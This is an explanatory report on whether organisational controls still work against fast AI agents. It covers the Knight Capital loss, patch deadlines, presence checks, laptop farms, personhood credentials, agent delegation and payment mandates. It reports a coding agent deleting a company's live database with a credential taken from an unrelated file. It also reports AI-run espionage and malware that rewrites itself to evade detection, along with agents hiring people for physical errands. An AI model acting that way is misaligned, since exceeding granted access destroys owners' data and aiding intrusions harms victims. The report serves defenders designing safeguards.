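If Knight's $2 million limit were checked every minute, unwanted positions could reach about $150 million at the firm's average pace. Checking every second could let them reach about $4.5 million, and checking before each order would hold them at $2 million.

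The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, with some requirements following that November, but Knight still had too few controls at the point where orders left the router. One control limited the price of those orders, but it didn't cover the 212 that caused the trouble. Knight had other controls at earlier stages, such as the system that received customers' orders, and it already used an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

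Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a different system had used test data to make live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

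Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

One of the missing controls would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check needs no estimate of how fast a normal trader works, because a router should not buy more shares than customers have ordered. The same kind of check could limit an AI agent. If a customer service agent has approval for one refund, the payment system can refuse a second, however quickly the agent requests it.

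Exchanges can also halt trading in one stock or across the market after a sharp price move. The harm stops during a halt, so people can take as long as they need to find out what happened. But a firm can lose a great deal without moving prices far, so halts protect the market better than they protect a firm with faulty software. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A halt set at 10% might have paused those 37 and missed many of the other 117.

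### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental businesses. Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. It used another credential it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

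Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had finished more than nine minutes earlier. The backups Railway kept with the volume were apparently deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

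The data survived because Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, so most of the delay came from trying to reach someone who could help.

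Railway's system took nine seconds to carry out the deletion, and it would have been just as fast if a person or an ordinary script had sent the same request. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains on Railway's behalf that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the API took effect at once. That arrangement makes sense if people make mistakes and programs do only what somebody has planned, but an agent can improvise like a person while using the interface meant for programs.

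The two companies disagree about the credential. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a credential to a particular purpose. Abdelwahab says narrower credentials existed, but admits that the process for creating them didn't make that option obvious. By both accounts, the agent had far more access than its job required.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, says that API deletions can now also be undone for 48 hours. Before the change, people had nine seconds to react to this kind of mistake. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and says that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

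A broader study suggests that how an AI system is deployed matters as much as the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. What people could stop or undo depended heavily on how much the system did before involving a user again. One of the 12 types of failure was a lack of timely intervention. All 12 occurred both when users took part in every step and when the system worked largely alone, so adding check-ins alone won't eliminate any of them. Because the cases come from databases of incidents that attracted attention, they can't show how often agents fail.

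### The 2025 espionage campaign

An outside attacker who uses AI can also leave defenders less time to react. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign in which Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

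The report gives examples of how the work was divided in two stages of an intrusion.

| Stage | Time the AI worked | Time the human operator spent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of AI work can in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once, so the human attacker's working day limits a campaign much less than it used to.

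The stages themselves still took hours, which leaves a defender some time. Anthropic corrected an early claim of thousands of requests per second to a peak of several per second. Even at that rate, an intruder may need to search for hours before it finds anything worth stealing. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it did things like report stolen credentials that didn't work.

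Anthropic's response took longer than either stage. Over ten days, it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

Some security specialists were unconvinced by the report. CyberScoop quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that existing tools already offered the same techniques and that outsiders had little way to check Anthropic's claims. The report also contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, other organisations can't tell whether they were victims too. These criticisms don't settle whether the AI did most of the work, but they do mean that the 80–90% figure rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

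Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on later cases, including indicators for several groups. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A third group copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. That averages about one set a minute for a day and a half, during which a person would need to sleep.

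Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how long a typical intrusion takes. It also doesn't say how long the same groups take without AI. Defenders can still use the cases to check whether they would react in time. Suppose a company's only security analyst works from nine to five on weekdays. If an intruder gets in at five on a Friday, she won't see the alert until Monday morning, 64 hours later, and a three-hour takeover will have finished on Friday evening.

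Detecting malware may also delay attackers less than it used to. Attackers once had to stop and rewrite their malware when a security product detected it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for such detections and rebuilt the malware automatically. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

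Many victims reacted far more slowly than these attackers worked. Criminals used one company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks, and a lone activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

### How quickly intruders move

Incident investigators have published broader figures that don't separate AI agents from people. One figure in Mandiant's yearly report is the median time between criminals breaking in and passing their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. According to Google Cloud, it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

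The 22 seconds covers only the hand-off, not the time the second group takes to do damage. The hand-off is so short because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, and doing so needs no AI. The short hand-off still affects how defenders should rank their alerts. A malicious advertisement that infects one laptop might look minor, and a team with too many alerts might leave it until the afternoon. In 2022 the second, more dangerous group would typically have arrived hours later, but now it may have access almost immediately.

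Other intruders stay hidden for longer. Mandiant (2026) says the median time before a victim discovers an intrusion rose in 2025, as espionage groups and malicious insiders tried to keep their access for as long as possible. The median rose from 11 to 14 days, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by another security company, Positive Technologies. Fourteen days is more than a hundred times as long as the three-hour cloud takeover, so an organisation that halves its detection time could still discover a similar takeover far too late.

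Early signs help only if somebody understands them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that in late May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity by AI agents under test, but that a wider investigation began only on 19 July.

An automatic response can cover the hours when nobody is available. At the company with one analyst, software could suspend an account as soon as it shows strong signs of a takeover and leave the analyst to decide on Monday whether to restore it. The verdict on a manual shut-off would then change from "fails" to "holds if reset", because the analyst would still make the final decision, but the account would already be suspended. Some innocent employees would lose access for a weekend. That may be acceptable for an account that can export every customer record, but less so for the account a hospital uses to order blood.

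### Deadlines for security fixes

A similar race begins when somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. The maker publishes a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. For years, attackers usually needed time to study a flaw and build a working attack, so organisations could give themselves days or weeks to install the fix.

For many flaws, defenders no longer have time to install a fix before attacks begin. Positive Technologies reports that Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploitation has fallen to minus seven days. The figure is negative because attackers often start using a flaw before the maker has released a fix or told the public about it. The average can hide wide variation, and attackers still exploit some flaws only after the fix appears.

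In June 2026, a binding directive from CISA (2026) shortened US federal agencies' deadlines for repairing high-risk flaws and allowed them to put off less serious ones. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that agencies have three days to repair the highest-risk flaws. The directive ranks a flaw by whether the affected system is open to the public, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them control of the system.

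CISA cited AI as one reason for the directive, pointing to the number of flaws it helps people find and the shorter time left to repair them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The agency urged organisations outside the government to adopt similar rules. Companies that supply cloud services to federal agencies must adopt matching requirements by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets those services.

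Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw seven days before the fix appears. An organisation that takes 14 days to install the fix is exposed for

7 + 14 = 21 days,

while one that takes three days is exposed for ten. The shorter deadline cuts the exposure by about half, but no deadline can remove the first seven days. During that time, an organisation has to rely on other measures, such as keeping the system off the public internet. Installing the fix also doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in, so someone still has to check for signs of a break-in.

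If automation lets an attacker try a hundred times as many systems a day, a 14-day patching deadline would have to shrink to about three hours and 20 minutes to keep the number of attempts the same. Few organisations could test and install a fix that quickly. The deadline "holds if reset" for flaws that attackers are slow to exploit, but fails for those they are already exploiting when the fix arrives.

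Organisations also have to be able to meet a stricter deadline. A 2021 directive had already set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to exploit. It required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that were late, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes. Tenable, which sells software for finding such flaws, cites Verizon figures in which the share of flaws that organisations had fully repaired fell in 2025 from 38% the year before. Letting agencies postpone less serious repairs should free some time for urgent ones.

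Rushing to install a fix is also risky, because a badly installed update can do as much damage as an attack. Knight Capital's loss began when it installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and an agency with three days to install a fix still has time for that check.

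## Checks that require a person to be in a place

An AI agent has no body, so a control that requires one ought to stop it however fast it works, but there are sometimes ways around these controls. A bank may ask a new customer to bring her passport to a branch, an employer may post a laptop to a new employee's home, and a water company may set up its pumps so that nobody can change their settings without turning a key at the site. These controls rely on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. However, the organisation often receives only a signal or a picture, which software may be able to produce. If someone really has to be present, the agent or the person behind it can sometimes pay somebody to be there.

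### Devices that must be nearby

A phone can sign its owner in on a nearby laptop over a wireless link. NIST requires such links to have a range of no more than 240 metres, so that the two devices have to be physically close. It chose that figure because it is the longest range it expects of a Bluetooth connection. A circle with that radius covers

π × 240² ≈ 181,000 square metres,

or about 25 football pitches, so the phone could easily be in another building.

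Requiring the user's phone to be near the computer that is signing in makes it harder for a distant attacker to connect his own computer to her phone. If he tricks her into approving a sign-in that he started in another country, it will fail because his laptop is out of her phone's range. But the rule only covers the distance between the two devices, so the user could be anywhere. If her phone is near her laptop, an agent running on the laptop meets the rule just as she would. The devices also meet it if both are in a house in New Jersey and somebody operates the laptop over the internet from another continent. Requiring a touch on a security key would at least show that somebody was in the house.

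NIST also lets some phones and laptops reuse the details of an earlier connection, so an assessor should ask whether a product checks proximity at every sign-in or only when the devices first connect.

### Faces and documents on camera

A bank without branches can't inspect a passport in person, so it may ask an applicant to photograph the document and record her face. This is a form of identity proofing, which Temoshok and colleagues define as a process in which an applicant provides evidence that reliably identifies her.

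A fraudster may try to fool the camera with a photograph or mask, known as a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's picture with fake video, so there is nothing in front of the lens. NIST's example is a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video of a real person.

NIST's rules for biometric sign-in address both presentation and injection attacks. NIST requires face recognition to include a test for presentation attacks, recommends one for fingerprints and irises, and doesn't allow voice recognition. Against injection, it recommends checking that the sensor and its device are working properly and that nobody has tampered with them. Passing both checks suggests that a real camera was looking at a living face, but doesn't show who will use the account afterwards.

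NIST says that fewer than 7% of fakes should get through in testing. That is a much looser standard than the one for strangers' faces, which the system may accept no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. A system that tests for presentation attacks may allow ten failures in a row before it imposes waits, and 100 before it stops accepting the face or fingerprint. If attempts were independent, a stranger would have about a 1% chance of getting in within 100 attempts. Someone with a fake that works 7% of the time would have a chance of

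1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

within the first ten. The real chance is probably lower, because a mask that fails once is likely to fail again. NIST also accepts a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device, so the fraudster would need the victim's phone as well.

A new applicant has no registered phone yet, so identity proofing lacks that second safeguard. The latest revision of NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* adds controls against injection and forged media. iProov (2025), which sells identity checks, says that organisations using automated remote checks at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels must now look for presentation attacks and signs of AI-generated media. It also says very few products can detect a replaced video stream, but this is a vendor's opinion of its competitors. Vendors' counts of caught deepfakes, like Live Nation's count of blocked bots,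 leave out the ones that got through, so the share of fakes that a product accepted in an independent test is more useful.

People may also trust a face on a screen even when it isn't part of a formal check. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message but found the call convincing. A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve large payments in the payment system with their own security key, even if the payment was agreed on a call.

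### Laptop farms

A company that hires remotely may never meet its employees. Posting a laptop to an employee's home seems to confirm where she lives, because somebody has to be there to receive it. North Korean IT workers got around this by paying people in the United States to receive the laptops and keep them running, and used them from overseas. Prosecutors call a house full of such computers a "laptop farm".

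One group got workers into more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, earned more than $5 million for the North Korean government, and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage. One overseas member also took export-controlled data from a defence contractor. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, to nine years in prison, and Zhenxing Wang, who hosted laptops at home, to seven years and eight months.

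The six American helpers received nearly $700,000 between them, or about

$700,000 ÷ 6 ≈ $117,000 each.

Physical presence cost the scheme at most 14% of its earnings, and at most $7,000 per employer. It was cheap because one person could provide it for many workers at once. Kejia Wang supervised at least five hosts, who together kept hundreds of computers in their homes. Each employer knew of one laptop at one address and could not see the others.

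Other cases followed the same pattern. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, was sentenced to five years and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. His customers got jobs at 40 US companies. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that two men who hosted laptops were sentenced to 18 months each. Chapman, a woman who ran a laptop farm from her home, had to pay back the $176,850 she had charged for her help and forfeit $284,000 meant for the North Koreans, according to Fortune (2025). The Record reports that an active-duty soldier was among the Americans convicted of helping such workers.

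Humans did these jobs, and the court cases don't show AI agents doing any of the work. The check would have failed in the same way with AI agents, because the employers' only evidence was that a laptop was running at an American address.

The need for an address eventually helped the police. In October 2024, they searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Eight other people charged in the Wang case are still at large, most of them in North Korea or China, according to The Record. The police could arrest only the people who had supplied the physical presence, and by then the scheme had been running for about three years.

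An employer can strengthen the check by handing over the laptop in person and confirming that the new employee matches both her identity document and the person who was interviewed. Someone could still send a stand-in, but she would have to show her face while using a stolen identity, which is riskier than accepting a parcel.

### Agents that hire people

The North Korean workers had to find willing helpers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise for people to do tasks that require physical presence. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible later that month. Ninety-nine of them (32.7%) had come through connections designed for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The number that agents decided to post could be lower, since a person can use those connections too, or higher,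 since an agent operating a web browser would have looked like a person.

Few of these offers led to work. The tasks had places for 12,049 workers, but only about 1% or 2% were filled, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's counts one uses. A reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, analysed 779 tasks from a snapshot taken at the end of May. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from people and 72 as coming from agents or bots, under only 20 names. About half of all the tasks required physical action, as did 54 of those 72. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival websites had almost no tasks.

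The website's labels for who posted a task aren't reliable. In February, it had labelled all 99 tasks that arrived through software connections as coming from humans. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed in October that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks. That month, somebody earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but the offer had come from a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the website.

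RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work, about a thousand for every task in the May snapshot. The evidence so far shows that agents can hire people, but it doesn't show that many agents do. Agents can also use ordinary websites, for example to order a courier. An assessor should therefore assume that an agent can pay someone a few tens of dollars to run a simple, lawful errand.

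Unlawful errands are easier to restrict. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and they judged 51 of those to be abusive. They point out that a careful poster could reword a task to get past such rules. The worker may still recognise that the errand is unlawful and refuse.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

A website could ask for proof that each account belongs to a real person without asking who she is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check depends partly on an offline event, such as an appointment or the issuing of a passport. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a valid credential without revealing which one.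 The website identifies her by a pseudonym used only there, so it can limit her to one account or ban her, but it can't link her to her accounts on other sites.

The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. It limits how many accounts each person can open. If each issuer gives a person only one credential, and a website accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 3,334 people.

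The credential doesn't show that its holder is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people could use the credential to vouch for their agents. A website's operator would know that a real person was behind the agent and could suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaved.

The best-known scheme is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal worked at OpenAI, though they say they don't favour any particular design. World offers three levels of check: a selfie, a government identity document, and an iris scan taken in person by a device called the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each business chooses the level it requires, that Zoom plans to use the system to verify people on video calls, and that DocuSign is testing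 it for signatures. An assessor needs to know which level a business has chosen, because a selfie is vulnerable to the camera attacks described above. According to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), World says it has verified about 18 million people.

Adler and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and they could lose access to services that require a credential based on one. People may speak less freely if they fear someone can trace the credential to them, even if nobody can. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, and any issuer that most websites rely on would gain great power. World's use of biometrics adds to the privacy concerns. In January 2025, Biometric Update reported that World still faced legal blocks and that Chile had acted against it for collecting children's biometrics.

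Holders can also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the account to a bot, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs. This has already happened on a small scale. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, which tested people at fixed times, rented their keys to others. In 2023, according to Biometric Update, World said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud involving its IDs. Biometric Update also repeated a report of iris scans on sale for less than $30, though nobody had established whether the scans were genuine. If a working credential cost $30, 10,000 of them would cost $300,000, compared with $250 for 10,000 CAPTCHA passes at 2.5 cents each.

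Porcelli proposes a system based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. The holder proves to an issuer that she has a state-issued identity and receives a fixed number of anonymous tokens, and she spends one each time she starts a session on a website. The most visitors she can appear to be on one website in a given period is

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + …,

where each *k* is the number of tokens she gets from one of the issuers the website accepts. With three issuers and 30 tokens from each, she could appear as up to 90 visitors. A website can't tell a rented token from one the holder has given to her own agent, so the system can only limit how many there are. Even that limit isn't yet secure, because today's wallets let one person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect tokens under each. *Clear Human Web* is a design, without a trial.

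Another approach is to check the holder again each time the credential is used. World has a face check that runs on the holder's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft specifications, current at the end of October, that would tie a fresh face check to a particular website's request. This would make a credential harder to sell outright, since the buyer would need the seller for every check. But a holder who is paid by the hour could look at the camera whenever the agent has to pass a check.

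### When hiring a body is costly or risky

An agent can pay someone to appear in its place, so whether a presence check still stops it depends on what that person charges and what the agent stands to gain. Suppose a bank gives $50 to anyone who opens an account at a branch with a passport. An agent might find somebody to go for $25 and keep the difference. But it could do this only once per passport, so requiring a visit would still limit the number of bonuses it could collect, even if it no longer deterred anyone.

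Hiring someone to visit in person costs much more if they have to impersonate someone else. Collecting a replacement bank card in another customer's name means committing a crime in front of a cashier and a security camera. The person hired may refuse, or may later tell the police who paid her. Some people will still agree for a large enough sum, as the laptop farms show, so a branch visit shouldn't be the only protection for a very large transfer.

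Presence checks are strongest when the physical act is itself the safeguard. The water company's pumps are protected this way if the key operates a switch that physically blocks changes and that software can't override. Neither a deepfake nor a rented credential would get past the switch. An outside attacker's agent would need somebody to break into the pumping station, and it's hard to hire a person for that through a public website. Changing a hundred pumps at a hundred stations would take a hundred break-ins, and the people hired to do them would be limited by human speed, fatigue and the need to travel to each station.

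The key gives less protection against a mistake by the company's own agent, because the agent can send a technician a work order, and she will probably turn the key if the order looks routine. The order therefore needs to state exactly what will change, and she needs time to check it. The company also has to make sure staff don't leave the key turned to save themselves a drive, because the agent could then change the settings at any time. An alarm that sounds when the key has stayed turned for more than an hour would reveal this.

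## Replacing a control that fails and testing the replacement

An organisation that finds a failing control could ban AI agents from the process, but it would lose their work, and an employee might use one anyway. It could instead consider five other options, in this order: remove the agent's ability to do the harm, cap how much it can do, make the action reversible, check the action automatically, and keep human review for the few decisions where it works. Most organisations will combine several of these. The order is a rule of thumb, and it favours controls that don't depend on anyone recognising a harmful action. An agent that can't change a supplier's bank details can't redirect a payment that way, even if nobody is watching, whereas a manager who reviews payments has to notice that the details are wrong.

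### Choosing a replacement

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay about 40 supplier invoices a day, worth $36,000 in total. The agent needs to pay existing suppliers, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details. If the company removes the agent's ability to do either, a clerk has to make those changes. With three changes a week at ten minutes each, that takes half an hour of her time per week.

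*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* goes further and proposes that an agent should start with no access at all. For each task, a policy authority outside the agent would grant a revocable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. However, somebody has to foresee what each task needs, and the agent gets stuck whenever they forget something. The proposal leaves open how detailed the permissions should be.

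The system that carries out the action has to enforce the restriction, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or use a forgotten credential to gain more access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a credential from an unrelated file, so taking an ability away from an agent also requires finding and cancelling old credentials.

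A cap is useful where the agent needs the ability but could overuse it. Suppose the furniture maker's payment system limits each payment to $10,000 and has no daily total. A clerk who takes six minutes over each payment can pay out at most $100,000 in an hour. An agent that makes 500 payments in an hour can pay out

500 × $10,000 = $5 million.

A $50,000 daily cap on total payments limits the loss to $50,000 a day, however many payments the agent attempts. Like a rate limit, the cap should cover the most recent 24 hours instead of resetting at midnight.

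Caps are easy to set up, but they sometimes block legitimate work. If the company's payments exceeded $50,000 on six days last year, a manager will have to raise the cap about six times a year. With a cap of $40,000, she might have to raise it every week, and she would probably start approving the increases without asking why. A faulty agent could also use up the whole allowance by nine in the morning and leave the real suppliers unpaid until the next day. Nor does a cap prevent losses that fit beneath it. On an average day $14,000 of the allowance is unused, so that much could be wrongly paid out every working day, or $3.5 million over a year of 250 working days.

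Making an action reversible interferes less with legitimate work, because the system doesn't refuse anything. The furniture maker could hold each payment for a day before the money leaves. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a mistake has a 30% chance of coming to light on any given day, a one-day hold catches 30% of mistakes and a five-day hold catches

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

But suppliers would wait five days for their money, and some might charge for late payment. The company could limit the long hold to a supplier's first payment and the first payment after its bank details change. The agent must not be able to end the hold itself. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, and for those the company has to rely on the other options.

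Automatic checks work at the agent's speed and don't tire. The most dependable ones compare an action with a record that the agent can't alter. For example, the payment system can match each invoice with an order and a delivery note, and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. But matching can't detect an error that is already in the order, and it stops some legitimate payments. If it wrongly stops 1% of 40 payments a day, the clerk has two to sort out each working week.

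A language model can make the check when the right answer depends on context. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* suggests applying fixed rules to the clear cases and using a model, which costs more, only for the rest. The checking software could then allow the request, remove sensitive information from it, refuse it or refer it to the user. A model will miss some harmful requests, so it shouldn't be the only protection against a large loss. In Anthropic's tester study, Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

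Human review comes last because it costs the most per decision and gets worse as the number of decisions grows. It is worth paying for when the reviewer can learn something the software can't, for instance by phoning a supplier to ask whether it has changed banks. NIST warns of approval fatigue, and also that an agent's requests for input can become requests for passwords. One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", in which the user approves the agent's plan for a task. This could replace fifty short decisions with one longer one, but the user can't judge steps the agent hasn't planned yet.

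### How delegation works

The payment system can apply different rules to an agent only if it can tell the agent from the clerk. Delegation makes this possible by giving the agent its own identity with limited authority, so it no longer uses a person's account.

The furniture maker first registers the agent, gives it its own credential and names the clerk as the person responsible for it. NIST recommends this arrangement because shared credentials make it hard to tell who did what. That difficulty matters most where an organisation may later have to prove who carried out a transaction, as with payments and health records.

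Next, the company decides what the agent may do. Traditional access tokens often carry a broad permission such as "payments". A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a permission include details, so the company can limit the agent to payments of up to $10,000 to suppliers already on its list.

When the agent starts work, it exchanges its credential for an access token that expires after perhaps ten minutes. Long-lived credentials tend to leak. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid. A ten-minute token would almost certainly have expired before anyone found it. The company can also use a standard called DPoP to tie the token to a cryptographic key held by the agent's software, so that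 a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

At 500 payments an hour, the agent could still make 83 payments in ten minutes, worth up to $830,000, so a short-lived token doesn't replace the limit on the daily total.

Each request then identifies both the agent and the clerk it is acting for. The payment system records both identities, along with the permission that allowed the payment. If a supplier later asks who approved a transfer, the company can see that the agent made it under authority from the clerk.

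The agent may also pass part of its job to another agent, for example one that reads scanned invoices. The second agent should get only the access it needs, and never more than the first has. If something goes wrong, the company can cancel either agent's authority without locking the clerk out of her account.

Delegation needs software support at every step, and much of the software agents use today lacks it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, the main standard for delegated access. Agents on employees' own computers also pose a problem because they often run under the employee's local account. NIST advises confining such agents to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and programs they can reach.

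### Standards for agent identity

Three bodies are working on common rules for agent identity, and none has yet finished a complete set.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. On 27 October it added Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series. But NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as potential, and NCCoE is accepting comments on a rolling basis. In September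 NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply whether a person or an agent holds the token.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards that let people use one account to sign in to many services, published South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. Its use cases include fast agents that cause consent fatigue and agents that delegate to other agents. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, the foundation said that people expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Some useful parts already exist. OpenID's Shared Signals specifications, final since 2025, let one service tell others that it has cancelled a credential, and its AuthZEN specification gives software a standard way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action.

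The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has one working group on how agents sign in for users and another on payments. The alliance wants users to be able to authorise an agent without giving it their passwords, see what it did and withdraw their permission, according to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. Its members have reason to cooperate, but they also compete. The alliance lists OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Okta among the companies whose representatives lead the sign-in group, and Amazon has been blocking rival shopping agents. NIST wrote in August that work on binding an agent's authenticator to a user's identity was "still in early phases".

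### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Suppose a customer wants running shoes in size 39 for no more than $120. She approves those conditions on her phone, and the agent presents the signed record with the order. The shop and the card company can then check whether the purchase meets her conditions, even if she is asleep when the agent buys the shoes.

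Two of the proposed schemes cover different parts of this work. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) standardises how people define and communicate their consent, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standardises how to record that consent as evidence. Google and Mastercard have contributed their schemes to FIDO, whose payments group will evaluate and develop them further. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*.

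EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the customer authorised, which they don't routinely share today. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so shops may have to support several. Companies are releasing new shopping agents while this work continues, according to McConvey's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026).

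Mandates should make disputes easier to settle, since a card company could compare the purchase with the customer's signed conditions. They help less when the conditions are vague, because almost any purchase fits "whatever I need for the trip". A limit on the price of each purchase isn't enough either, because an agent that misreads an error message might buy the same $120 shoes five times. The mandate therefore also needs a limit on total spending, and somebody has to track how much the agent has spent.

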